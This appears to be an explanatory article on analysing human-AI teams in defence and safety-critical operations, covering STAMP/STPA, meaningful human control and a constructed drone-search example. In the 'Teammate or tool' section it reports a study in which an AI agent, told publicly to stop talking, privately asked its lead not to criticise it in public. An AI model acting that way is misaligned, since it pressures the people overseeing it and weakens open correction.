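# Sociotechnical Systems Analysis of Human-AI Teams in Safety-Critical and Defence Operations

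## Why a human-AI team is analysed as one system

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, technology, tasks and organisation whose joint behaviour produces the outcome. Hospital wards and warship operations rooms are examples. Sociotechnical systems analysis examines the whole system to find ways its parts can combine to cause harm, including when no part has broken and nobody has disobeyed an instruction. Analysts have used it in aviation, rail transport, health care and military command. Some of the teams they study now include artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the earlier reasoning still applies.

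### From coal seams to levels of control

The idea began in British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for working practices that could raise output without much new capital. The industry had just been nationalised, productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism among the miners who stayed averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men on a new seam working in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. The usual mechanised method, "longwall" mining, gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors. Trist reports high productivity, low absenteeism and few accidents on the new seam.

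Trist concluded that the machinery had not dictated the organisation, because managers and miners could have extended the longwall pattern and chose not to. He proposed treating a workplace as a social system and a technical system, whose fit with each other determines both economic performance and job satisfaction. The episode is thin evidence, since Trist was describing his own project three decades later. Better roof control had also opened the new seam to a different mining method, so the engineering and the organisation changed together. The unit of study lasted, and Trist, Higgin and colleagues went on to treat each production unit in a group of Durham pits as one sociotechnical system.

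Waterson, Robertson and colleagues (2015), in *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science*, describe two decades of sociotechnical work on jobs and new technology before researchers applied the same ideas to accidents. Interest grew after the disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge.

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, and his group began by designing safety systems for industrial plants. Accident records led them to study the operators' displays, then the people who prepare the operators' work, then managers, and finally legislation. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranges these as levels of one control structure: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself, which sits next to the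 hazardous process. Laws, regulations, policies and plans pass down, and each level adds local detail. Safety depends on this flow and on the logs, incident reports and reviews that pass back up.

Rasmussen uses the Zeebrugge ferry accident as an example. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers, scheduling and operation each made savings that seemed sensible from their own position. Together, these savings made the ferry less stable and changed how it docked, until a single act on board could trigger the accident. None of these people could see how much the others had already weakened the defences. Rasmussen also observed that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law, so managers and lawmakers may be governing a kind of work that no longer exists.

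### Emergence, and what failure-based methods miss

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes safety as an emergent property, which belongs to the whole system and arises from the way its parts interact. Its example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The lander's software was meant to stop the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs signalled touchdown. The legs also produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, high above the ground. Engineers knew about this signal and considered it normal, but the software registered it as a landing. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the engines would have cut out at 40 metres and the lander would have hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

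Leveson argues that the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified. However, SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the review board had no flight data to confirm its finding, so other causes remain possible. Dr. Dobb's also reports that there was a requirement to ignore false touchdown signals, but it did not describe them, and the programmers failed to allow for them. Even so, the missing knowledge lay between two groups of competent people, and inspecting the legs or the code alone would not have revealed it.

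Two standard methods of safety engineering start from component failure. In a fault tree, the analyst puts an unwanted event at the top and works down through "and" and "or" branches to the faults that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. For the lander's leg sensor, this list would include entries such as "no signal" and "signal stuck on". A brief pulse from a healthy sensor is not a failure, so nothing in the method would lead the analyst to list it.

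The arithmetic behind these methods has the same blind spot. If a system needs all of its *n* parts, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If every term is 1, R is 1, but the lander can still crash. R is the probability that no part fails, and accidents can happen without a part failing. Leveson lists the conditions for studying parts separately and adding up the results. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and have no feedback loops among them, and it must be possible to examine their interactions in pairs. Human-AI teams easily violate these conditions. For example, an operator who finds that the software is usually right may check it less (researchers call this automation bias), and then the operator's error rate depends on the software's record.

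How far does the criticism go? Nothing in the notation of a fault tree stops an analyst from adding "normal pulse read as touchdown". But an analyst who can add it has already found the interaction by some other route. Failure analysis also remains necessary, because sensors do break, and Leveson's own approach keeps component failure among the causes it covers. (She invented that approach, so her claims for its superiority need support from other people.)

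In Leveson's second example, a Navy pilot on a ferry flight aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead and fired, as the test plan required. An antenna blocked the dummy's path. The software was designed to substitute a missile in a better position in such cases, and it fired a live one. This happened even though the pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed. Leveson gives no date or source for the episode, so it can illustrate the problem but not prove how common it is.

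### Interdependence, authority and feedback

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system doing interdependent work towards a shared goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee's report written with military operations in mind, uses a similar definition and emphasises interdependence. A soldier who relies on a map and a helmet does not form a team with them, and several people who report separately to one officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. By the same reasoning, image-recognition software that files its results in an archive is equipment. If its results determine where an operator points a camera, and the camera's direction determines what the software processes next, the operator and the software are interdependent and need to be analysed together.

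Authority is the right to decide, act or overrule, and calling a human and an AI a team does not establish who has it. The committee rejects the idea that teammates must have equal authority or responsibility, and it reports broad agreement among researchers that the human should be in charge. However, a human who is formally in charge may still lack meaningful control. A NATO working group whose criteria the committee cites held that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An operator who has only two seconds to press a veto button does not have enough time, and probably does not have enough understanding either.

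Leveson's accident model, STAMP, builds on a loop in which a controller issues control actions and receives feedback, the information that comes back to it. The controller can be a person, machine or organisation. Its process model is what it believes, or has stored, about the state of the thing it controls. Even a fully competent controller can do something disastrous if its process model is false.

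The shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988, which killed 290 people, shows how feedback can go wrong with no AI involved. The ship's systems correctly indicated that the aircraft was climbing, but key crew members reported that it was descending. Mitt Regan, a Georgetown jurisprudence professor, revisits the case in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). The display showed altitude but not its rate of change, so the crew had to compare readings and calculate the change in their heads or by hand during a firefight. A systems engineer had proposed showing the rate, but the designers left it out. The official investigation attributed the crew's mistake to human error under stress, which may well be correct but doesn't identify anything a designer could change.

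Some researchers dislike the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it leads people to expect too much of a machine, and prefers terms such as "supertools". The National Academies committee keeps the word, partly because military teams have long included animals and partly because research on teams is useful here. An analyst does not need to settle the disagreement, because the dependencies between people and machine are the same under either term.

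### One person with one machine

Most of what researchers know about people and automation comes from studies of a single operator with a single machine. In *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), Naikar and colleagues argue that real operations involve many people and machines, spread over distance and time. Their main target is the levels-of-automation scale, which runs in ten steps from fully manual to fully automatic. They criticise the scale for what it leaves out, but accept that research based on it has been useful, for instance in showing that people who only supervise automation struggle to notice and diagnose its faults.

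In several of its middle steps, the machine proposes an action and the human approves or vetoes it. In a study of military transport scheduling that Naikar and colleagues cite, the machine's proposals were usually out of date because circumstances, including the commander's priorities, had changed. Planners considered a wider range of solutions once they could adjust the machine's parameters and add their own options. Approval also means little when the human cannot judge the proposal. Go and chess grandmasters, for example, have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was brilliant or a blunder. The upper steps let the machine act on its own, which is hard to defend while AI systems still fail unpredictably. Every step also describes only one human working with one machine on one task.

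Field studies show what is missed when the members of a team are studied separately. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched navigation on a US Navy ship, the USS Palau, where ten people worked together to fix the ship's position and no single person could be said to have determined it. Researchers on US aircraft carriers saw the formal hierarchy give way to flatter, informal arrangements as conditions changed, without anybody planning it. Studying members in pairs also leaves gaps. A team of three people and three machines contains fifteen possible pairs, and a study of all fifteen would still miss any harm that arises only when three members interact.

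Naikar and colleagues therefore argue that the unit of analysis should be the network of people, machines and surroundings. For design, they suggest cognitive work analysis, a family of models describing the constraints within which people and machines can organise work. Their diagnosis is well supported, since even recent research on human-autonomy teaming mostly studies one person with one machine. Their remedy is more speculative, because it extrapolates from the human crews in those field studies to how people and AI should reorganise themselves, and because the paper's own example, an ambulance dispatch service, is hypothetical.

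### What defence adds

In the armed forces, this kind of self-organisation conflicts with the command hierarchy, in which commanders assign authority over the use of force to particular people. If operators and software take over one another's tasks as the situation demands, it must still be clear who held that authority at the moment of firing. The analysis should therefore include Rasmussen's upper levels, because doctrine, engagement criteria and training shape what a crew can do long before a mission starts.

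An enemy will also try to control what the team sees. Machine-learning systems can struggle with data that differs only slightly from their training data, and attackers can craft inputs to mislead them. The National Academies committee therefore expects that operators may have to watch for attacks on top of their other work. Leveson gives the example of Stuxnet, a malicious program that fed the controller of Iranian centrifuges false information about how fast they were spinning, so that it kept speeding them up until they wore out. She argues that one analysis can cover both accidents and attacks, because in each case a controller acts on a false process model. That seems right for tracing how harm happens, but such an analysis helps less with estimating how likely the harm is, because an enemy adapts to what the defender does.

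Time pressure can come from the team's own side. Regan discusses Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where algorithms list possible targets and people decide whether to strike. Critics argue that an instruction to hit as many targets as possible, as fast as possible, left people less able to weigh other information and so more inclined to accept the machine's list. Regan offers no measurements to support this argument. If the critics are right, the danger comes from a commander's demand for speed combined with software that can meet it, and a test of the algorithm's accuracy would not reveal it. Naikar and colleagues count poor maps and broken satellite links among the ordinary conditions of military work. Under these conditions, feedback arrives late or not at all, and each agent keeps acting on outdated information.

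The remaining difference is legal responsibility for the use of force. The US Department of Defense's weapons directive, in the 2012 version that the National Academies committee quotes, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This means human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not control of every moment. Regan criticises international talks for concentrating on weapons that select and strike targets unaided and neglecting decision support, where the law is equally at stake. He proposes sharing accountability among engineers, operators and governing bodies before, during and after deployment. An analysis can show which of them controlled what, but whether that makes any of them liable is a legal question.

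Leveson would keep AI out of nuclear command and control entirely. She argues that no analysis, including her own, can yet justify the trust AI would need there.

### The 2022 research agenda and what followed

The National Academies committee found in 2022 that the methods for analysing human-AI teams were not ready. AI developers often ignored established practice for designing around people and seldom studied the setting where a system would be used. The committee cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand. It found little guidance on testing a team near the limits of what the AI can do. Most work on military requirements assumed software that behaves the same way every time, and the Department of Defense had no system for periodically checking whether a model still suited its operating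 conditions. The committee asked for new ways to design and test such teams, research on how to write their requirements, and project teams that combine computer science with human factors, social science and systems engineering.

Naikar and colleagues later extended the object of study from the pair to the network. They also took account of a change in the technology. The committee had described neural networks that work well only in very narrow applications, but by 2023 general language models could take on new tasks with few or no examples. That makes a fixed list of the AI's tasks less dependable, because an operator can ask such a system for things its designers never planned. Regan names this kind of informal reliance as a risk, and extended the analysis to a system's whole life cycle, from the first decision to develop it through to its retirement. A UN General Assembly resolution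 of December 2024 on military AI covers the same life cycle. The papers by Naikar and colleagues and by Regan are both conceptual, and neither reports a trial of a method for testing a team at the limits of its AI, which the committee had put first among its requests on design and testing.

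## Setting the scope and choosing a method

Before picking a method, an analyst has to decide which outcomes count as losses, where the system ends, what conditions it will face, which people and machines to model, and who may give orders to whom. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later. For example, if the analyst leaves a helicopter out of the model, no method will reveal the risk of a collision with it.

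### Losses, boundary and authority in a constructed drone team

In a constructed example, a reconnaissance team is searching a valley for a missing patrol. A command post, C, runs the operation. The mission operator, M, decides where the drones search, and the vehicle operator, V, supervises how they fly. An AI planner, P, analyses the drones' images and positions and proposes new search tasks, such as a second pass over a wood. M approves or rejects each proposal, and P sends the approved tasks to the drones. If M's link to P fails, P issues new tasks itself over a separate link. The model treats the three drones as one node, D. A helicopter crew, H, is flying in the same airspace, ready to pick up the patrol.

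A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the operation will not accept. Here the losses are a collision between a drone and the helicopter, and a failed search, in which the patrol is in the valley but the team does not find it in time. The list must include the failed search because otherwise the analyst could recommend preventing every collision by keeping the drones on the ground.

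The boundary should include everyone whose actions can contribute to a loss. H belongs inside, despite being outside the drone team and taking no orders from M, because a collision depends as much on H's route as on the drones'. Whoever wrote the rule that lets P take over also belongs inside, since they could change it. Weather, terrain and enemy jamming stay outside as operating conditions because nobody in the system controls them. Merging the drones into a single node, D, keeps the model small, but the model then cannot show one drone getting in another's way. An analyst concerned about that would have to split D.

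For operating conditions, the National Academies committee recommends describing the users, their activities, the division of work between people and machines, the surroundings, and the range of situations that can arise. Rare situations are the hardest to describe because they often involve subtle interactions that nobody expected. For the drone team, the description should at least cover working, failed and intermittent links, fog, a tired operator, and a search area that C changes halfway through.

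The remaining item is authority. The National Academies committee points out that calling an agent autonomous leaves open whom it is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. After M's link fails, P is autonomous from M in issuing search tasks, but V can still recall a drone. Listing these relationships in a table makes them easier to check.

| Decision in the constructed example | While M's link works | After M's link fails |
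|---|---|---|
| Search area and airspace limits | C sets them and M enters them into P | C can change them, but M cannot enter the change |
| New search task | P proposes, M approves or rejects | P issues the task |
| Hold, change of height or recall of a drone | V orders it and can override a search task | V keeps this authority |
| Helicopter's route | H chooses it within C's limits | No change |

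Filling in the table raises questions that the team description left open. Does V find out that M's link has failed? Can anyone order P to stop issuing tasks, or can V only undo them one at a time? The designers should answer these questions before the analysis continues, or the analyst should record the answers as unknown.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military discussions often describe authority with three labels. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can step in at the time. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article by a US Army judge advocate, describes "the loop" as a general term for a decision-making process. A team has many such processes, so an analyst still has to ask which one a label refers to.

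Usage also varies. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) describes a person who can "approve or veto" every significant action as in the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate approval from veto by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate, and in the loop, if the system stops, but a switch, and on the loop, if it goes ahead. On the levels-of-automation scale, the dividing line is between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless the human vetoes in time. Although these levels are adjacent, a distracted operator holds up the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

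The test applies to one decision at a time. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. No single label fits the whole constructed drone team, because M is in the loop for search tasks and V is on the loop for flight. When M's link fails, M drops out of the loop for new tasks while V's position stays the same.

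People can also exercise control beforehand, by setting limits on what the system may do. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory write that this may be the only feasible control when communications fail, when the system must respond faster than a person can, or when there are too many systems to supervise. For example, C might forbid P in advance to send any drone above a certain height. Such limits depend on somebody having foreseen the situation. Baum and Laux add that people must be able to revise the limits after seeing how the system behaves, because otherwise the limits are ordinary design decisions and not oversight.

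Even an accurate label does not show whether a person has meaningful control. If M has orders to approve every proposal within five seconds, M is still a gate but has almost no discretion. Boardman and McNeish describe the risk of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy or to take the blame. A person can also have control without being in any of P's loops, as C does through the authority to call off the search.

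*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes four properties that would make a person's role more than nominal. Authorised people can reject the model's output without disrupting the work. They can see which model, data and rules shaped it. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review. Finally, the output cannot directly trigger force, coercion or another strategically consequential action. P's takeover rule does badly on the first property because M can no longer reject anything. It breaches the last if a search task counts as strategically consequential, which the commander would have to decide. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a NATO research group likewise treats meaningful human control as part of a complex sociotechnical system, not as a simple attribute. The analyst therefore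 adds to each row of the authority table how much time the person has and what they can see.

### Teammate or tool

The best argument for calling an AI system a tool concerns responsibility. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, reports Shneiderman's view that calling AI systems teammates suggests agency is spread across the team, which makes it unclear who answers for the result. He argues that the term "supertools" instead directs designers towards predictable behaviour and clear human responsibility.

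*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives this worry some support. It reports interviews with 17 Google employees about an AI agent that had its own account in their teams' chats and documents. The employees disagreed about what the agent was. One participant's team gave it a name and female pronouns, while another participant insisted, "My teammates are humans". When an engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking not to be given such feedback in public, and a colleague concluded that it had feelings. The study suggests that people can quickly start treating software as a colleague, but it is weak evidence about drone crews because the participants were office workers and the developers had instructed the agent to be friendly.

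The case for the term "teammate" rests on the need for coordination. The National Academies committee argues that the more capable a technology becomes, the more it has to coordinate with the people around it. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) makes the related argument that newer AI agents need new rules for delegation and for sharing responsibility, because they adapt to changing circumstances and make decisions independently. Unlike a shovel, P has to be told when the search area changes. A team member does not need human-like abilities. The committee gives the example of the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where rescue workers, search dogs and drones depended on one another although a dog does not search the way a person does.

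Calling P a "tool" or a "teammate" can affect what an analyst draws, although Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and prefer the word "sidekick". An analyst who thinks of P as a tool will probably draw it as part of M's equipment and attribute every search task to M. This works while M approves each task, but once the link fails, P issues tasks that M cannot see and that are still attributed to M in the model. An analyst who thinks of P as a teammate will draw a separate agent with its own information and control actions, but may also assume that it will notice trouble as a colleague would, or give it a share of the blame. It is safer to give P its own place in the model and to name an accountable person beside each action it can take.

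### Which kind of human-AI team?

Evidence about one human-AI team may not apply to another. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experimental studies by their teams' interdependence, roles, leadership and communication. Interdependence is sequential if members take turns, reciprocal if two members go back and forth, and intensive if everyone interacts as a unit. Roles are functional if members cannot swap them and divisional if they can. One designated member may lead, or several may share the leadership. Communication runs up and down a hierarchy (a chain) or freely among all members (a star). Five combinations of these four traits account for 42 of the studies.

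| Type of team | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 2 | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | 3 or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 2 | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | 2 | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 4 |
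| Group equanimity | 3 or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 3 |

In a typical AI assistant study, the software suggests a label for a picture and the person makes the final choice. In one study of paired equanimity, a person and an AI pass a ball to each other in the video game Rocket League. Both studies pair one human with one AI, but a finding about shared leadership in the game would be hard to apply to picture labelling, where the person makes every final decision.

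The constructed drone team does not fit any of the five types. While the link works, M and P resemble an AI assistant pair, so studies of how people accept or reject recommendations are relevant to them. The team as a whole is closer to ad hoc dependency. In one study of that type, an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer took reconnaissance photographs together. Those three shared the leadership, whereas C and M are in charge of the drone team. The traits describe a team at one moment, so the analyst should describe the drone team twice, once with M's link working and once without it. A trial in which M approves P's proposals would provide little evidence about what happens after the link fails.

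Hughes and Habli searched only for papers that used "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so they may have missed studies of "human-autonomy teams". Only one author coded the studies. The traits they use also do not separate tools from teammates. 25 of the 54 studies would not count as studies of teams if a teammate had to be more than a tool and have abilities of its own.

### Finding out how people do the work

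Procedures and design documents describe work as imagined, which is the work their writers assume people do. Work as done is what people actually do, and it differs because procedures cannot cover every circumstance and people find quicker ways. The Google agent made errors because of this difference. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it cited stale notes as settled policy. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, where the tags only added noise. An analyst who reads only the documents can make the same kind of mistake.

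The National Academies committee considers field observation and interviews the best ways to learn about the setting. An observer can see habits that people no longer notice in themselves, but may never see a link fail in only a few shifts. Interviews can cover rare events and the reasons for people's actions, though they rely on memory, which can be wrong. It helps to ask each person separately who may give the AI orders. A Google employee compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do, a problem that an organisation chart does not show.

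Logs record what happened and when. If M approves most proposals within two seconds, M may not be reading them, although an expert with easy decisions could produce the same log. Records of communication are useful even without the content of the messages. In one study the committee cites, an AI system volunteered information less often than its human teammates, and over time the humans volunteered less too. Simulation can stage events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for, but the committee warns that a simulation without real-world uncertainty leaves out something critical.

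When these sources disagree, the analyst should investigate before deciding which version to model. For example, if the procedure requires M to inspect every image but the logged times are too short for that, the analyst should ask M what happens in practice.

### When the system does not exist yet

Nobody can observe work with a system that is still being designed. *The machine as a partner* describes PRODEC, a method that addresses this problem. The team first asks experts how they do the job and breaks it down into tasks. From these tasks, the team works out which functions people and machines need to perform, builds a prototype, and has experts use it in a simulation. The team then compares the prescribed task with the activity, meaning what people did, and revises the task analysis. The team repeats this cycle until the results are satisfactory.

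The paper's main case is MOHICAN, a project on a virtual assistant for fighter pilots. Through interviews and group sessions with pilots, the researchers identified three permanent processes, such as piloting, and eight temporary ones, such as avoiding a threat from the ground. They derived 21 functions from these processes. Three pilots then flew five rounds of simulations lasting about an hour each. A hidden person simulated the assistant's voice functions that did not exist yet, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz". The first round showed that pilots needed reminders of the safe altitude and heading, a need the initial task analysis had missed, and the next version of the assistant provided them. The pilots trusted this function in easy conditions, but their trust fell sharply when the scenario became harder.

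Finding a missing function before anyone builds the real system is a useful result. The evidence for PRODEC as a whole is more limited. It comes from three pilots and from the method's own developers, who call it a work in progress. The scenarios also became harder as the assistant improved, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The same approach would suit the constructed drone team. Experienced operators could play M and V while a hidden colleague plays P, and the experimenter could cut M's link without warning to see whether V notices. This would test the procedures and displays, but it would be a poor guide to P's errors, because a person playing P has common sense that the software may lack. Any conclusion that depends on P's behaviour should therefore stay marked as an assumption until there is a prototype to test.

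### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what the analyst still needs to know. The effort ratings in the table are rough judgements for a team about the size of the drone team.

| Method | Question answered | Input | Output | Effort | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Which control actions could lead to a loss, and how? | Losses, controllers, control actions and feedback | Unsafe control actions, their causes, and safety requirements | Medium to high | Informal work missing from the control model |
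| STPA's team extensions | Which actions by several controllers are hazardous together? | An STPA model plus shared and changing authority | Unsafe combinations of control actions and their causes | High, because combinations multiply | Informal work, as in STPA |
| EAST | Who does what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what? | Observation, communication records and interviews | Linked task, social and information networks | High | Whether a given link or action is hazardous |
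| FRAM | How can ordinary variation in several functions combine? | Accounts of everyday work | A map of functions and of how variation spreads | Medium to high | Who has authority over what |
| Cognitive work analysis | Within what constraints can people and machines organise the work? | Documents, expert interviews and observation | Models of purposes, decisions, strategies and possible divisions of work | High if the analyst uses every model | Specific sequences that lead to harm |
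| Interaction failure analysis | How can exchanges between a person and an AI go wrong? | A step-by-step account of the exchanges and the AI's known limits | A list of interaction failures and their effects | Low to medium | Harm that starts elsewhere in the team or organisation |

A second method is worth the effort when the first needs information that nobody has, or when it would miss a likely path to one of the losses. If a team already exists but nobody is sure who directs whom, EAST can provide that information for STPA. If crews routinely depart from their procedures, FRAM can reveal variation that an STPA model built from those procedures would miss. If designers have not yet divided the work between people and machines, cognitive work analysis can suggest divisions for analysts to screen using STPA.

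For the constructed drone team, STPA with a team extension is a sensible start because V and P can both direct the drones and P's authority changes when M's link fails. If M appears from the logs to be approving proposals without reading them, interaction failure analysis could be added with little extra work. If both methods rely on the same interviews, agreement between them is only weak evidence that the findings are correct, because a mistake in the interviews will appear in both results.

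## Finding unsafe control actions with STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm before it does. It is based on STAMP, Leveson's accident model, which treats safety as a control problem. A safe system stays within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when the people, machines and rules in the system fail to enforce one of them. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the limits, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. As a result, the analysis produces no accident rate to compare with a target.

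### The control loop

In STAMP's control loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process and uses feedback to update its process model, which is its picture of that process. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also includes a control algorithm, which is the program, procedure or reasoning the controller uses to choose an action.

One of their examples is a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, would open only after switches had detected weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not activate and the automation registered the aircraft as still in the air. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. Instead the engines pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Keeping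 the reversers closed would have been correct in flight, and raising engine power would have been correct if the reversers had opened.

Missing feedback can also cause problems that seem to come from a weak component. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary, and stronger pedals would only have hidden the problem.

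### Step one: losses and hazards

The constructed drone team from the previous section has two losses: a collision between a drone and the helicopter, and a search that fails to find the patrol in time. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. Two hazards are enough for the constructed team:

- H-1: A drone and the helicopter are closer together than the minimum separation.
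- H-2: The drones leave a part of the valley where the patrol could be unsearched for too long.

"M's link fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who starts from causes tends to find only the accidents that those causes suggest. "A drone is in the air" does not belong either, since the team cannot search without flying. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the list is meant to define what unsafe means. They suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

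Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. H-1 becomes the requirement that the drones and the helicopter always keep the minimum separation. A second constraint requires that, if they come too close, someone or something must detect it and move them apart. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as a collision-warning device, because choosing one this early could rule out a better one.

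### Step two: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram of the control loops, with authority running from top to bottom. Downward arrows are control actions and upward arrows are feedback. A table can hold the same information. The feedback entries below are also made up for this example. In a real analysis, they would come from the crew and the designers.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
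|---|---|---|---|
| C, command post | M, V and H | Set the search area and airspace limits, end the search | Radio reports from M, V and H |
| M, mission operator | P | Approve or reject a task, enter the area and limits | Proposed tasks, images, drone positions |
| P, AI planner | D | Issue a search task | Images and drone positions |
| V, vehicle operator | D | Hold, change height, recall | Drone positions and condition |
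| H, helicopter crew | The helicopter | Choose route and height | Instruments, the view outside, messages from C |

This step can reveal flaws before any formal search for them. In the constructed team, M approves tasks that could send a drone across the helicopter's path, but only C hears from H. D also takes orders from both P and V, so two orders that are each reasonable could be hazardous together.

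An arrow in the diagram means that a controller can give an order, whether or not anyone obeys it. Deciding which way an arrow points can be harder. P's proposals prompt M to act, but they count as feedback because M is free to reject them. If M had standing orders to accept every proposal, P would in effect be controlling M. Leveson and Thomas think that a mistake here usually does little damage. An analyst who draws a command as feedback will still ask in the fourth step what happens when it is late or missing.

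### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas give four ways this can happen. The controller can withhold the action, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The results for M's action "approve new task" in the constructed example are below.

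| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | M does not approve a task over the wood when the patrol is there and no other task covers it | H-2 |
| Given | M approves a task when its route passes within the minimum separation of the helicopter's route | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | M approves a task after the drone's remaining battery has become too low to complete it | H-2 |
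| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because an approval is a single command with no duration | None |

Every entry names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context must describe the actual conditions. "M approves a task when M wrongly thinks the helicopter has left" includes one explanation for the approval and leaves out others, such as M being too busy to check. "M approves a task, causing a collision" gives the result but not the circumstances that made the approval dangerous.

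V could notice the conflict and recall the drone, but the entry stays in the table because STPA is a worst-case method and V might be looking elsewhere. The method therefore makes dangers hard to dismiss, though it also treats remote possibilities the same as daily ones. Someone then has to set priorities, and Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they trace back to.

They also describe the four types as provably complete. That may be true, but an analysis that uses all four can still be incomplete, because each type can have any number of contexts and the analyst has to think of them. For example, an analyst who forgot about the helicopter would not write the second row.

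The analyst turns that row into a safety constraint by reversing it: M must not approve a task whose route passes within the minimum separation of the helicopter's route. M currently cannot comply because M cannot see where the helicopter is going.

### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe one could still lead to a hazard. The analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action. The controller may have failed physically, followed a bad procedure, obeyed an unsafe order from another controller or had a false process model. The analyst must also explain why a process model was false, since feedback can be wrong, late, missing, or correct but misread.

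One scenario in the constructed example shows how M could approve a task that puts a drone in the helicopter's path. H changes route to avoid fog and tells C by radio, but C is busy and does not pass the message on. M, still thinking of the old route, approves a proposal from P that seems sensible. The scenario leads to two requirements. M must have the helicopter's current route before approving a task that could come near it, and M must be able to tell when that information is out of date. If a map kept showing the last known route without marking it as old, M would feel better informed but make the same mistake.

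The other kind of scenario begins with a correct decision. M might approve a task while the airspace is clear, and a weak radio link might delay P's order to the drone until the helicopter has arrived. The drone might also fly a task that M never approved, which happens by design after M's link fails. Constraints on M cannot prevent that, so P's own action "issue a search task" needs a table too.

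To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas add only the question of whether an adversary could cause each scenario. In the constructed example, an enemy could send false helicopter positions or jam C's radio. The requirement that M can recognise outdated information would help against jamming but not against convincing false positions.

### One operator and a plan that keeps changing

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applied the four steps to a very similar arrangement, in which one operator sets the aims of a mission, software works out a plan for several uncrewed aircraft, and the operator approves or denies it. Such systems are appealing because one person can supervise more vehicles than they can control directly, about twelve rather than four or five according to earlier research cited in the paper.

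They list three unsafe control actions for plan approval: not approving a plan that meets the objectives, approving one that does not, and approving a good plan so late that it no longer works. Three of their scenarios explain the late approval. In one, a plan becomes urgent while it awaits approval and nothing alerts the operator. In another, circumstances change between approval and execution, so the aircraft follows an outdated plan.

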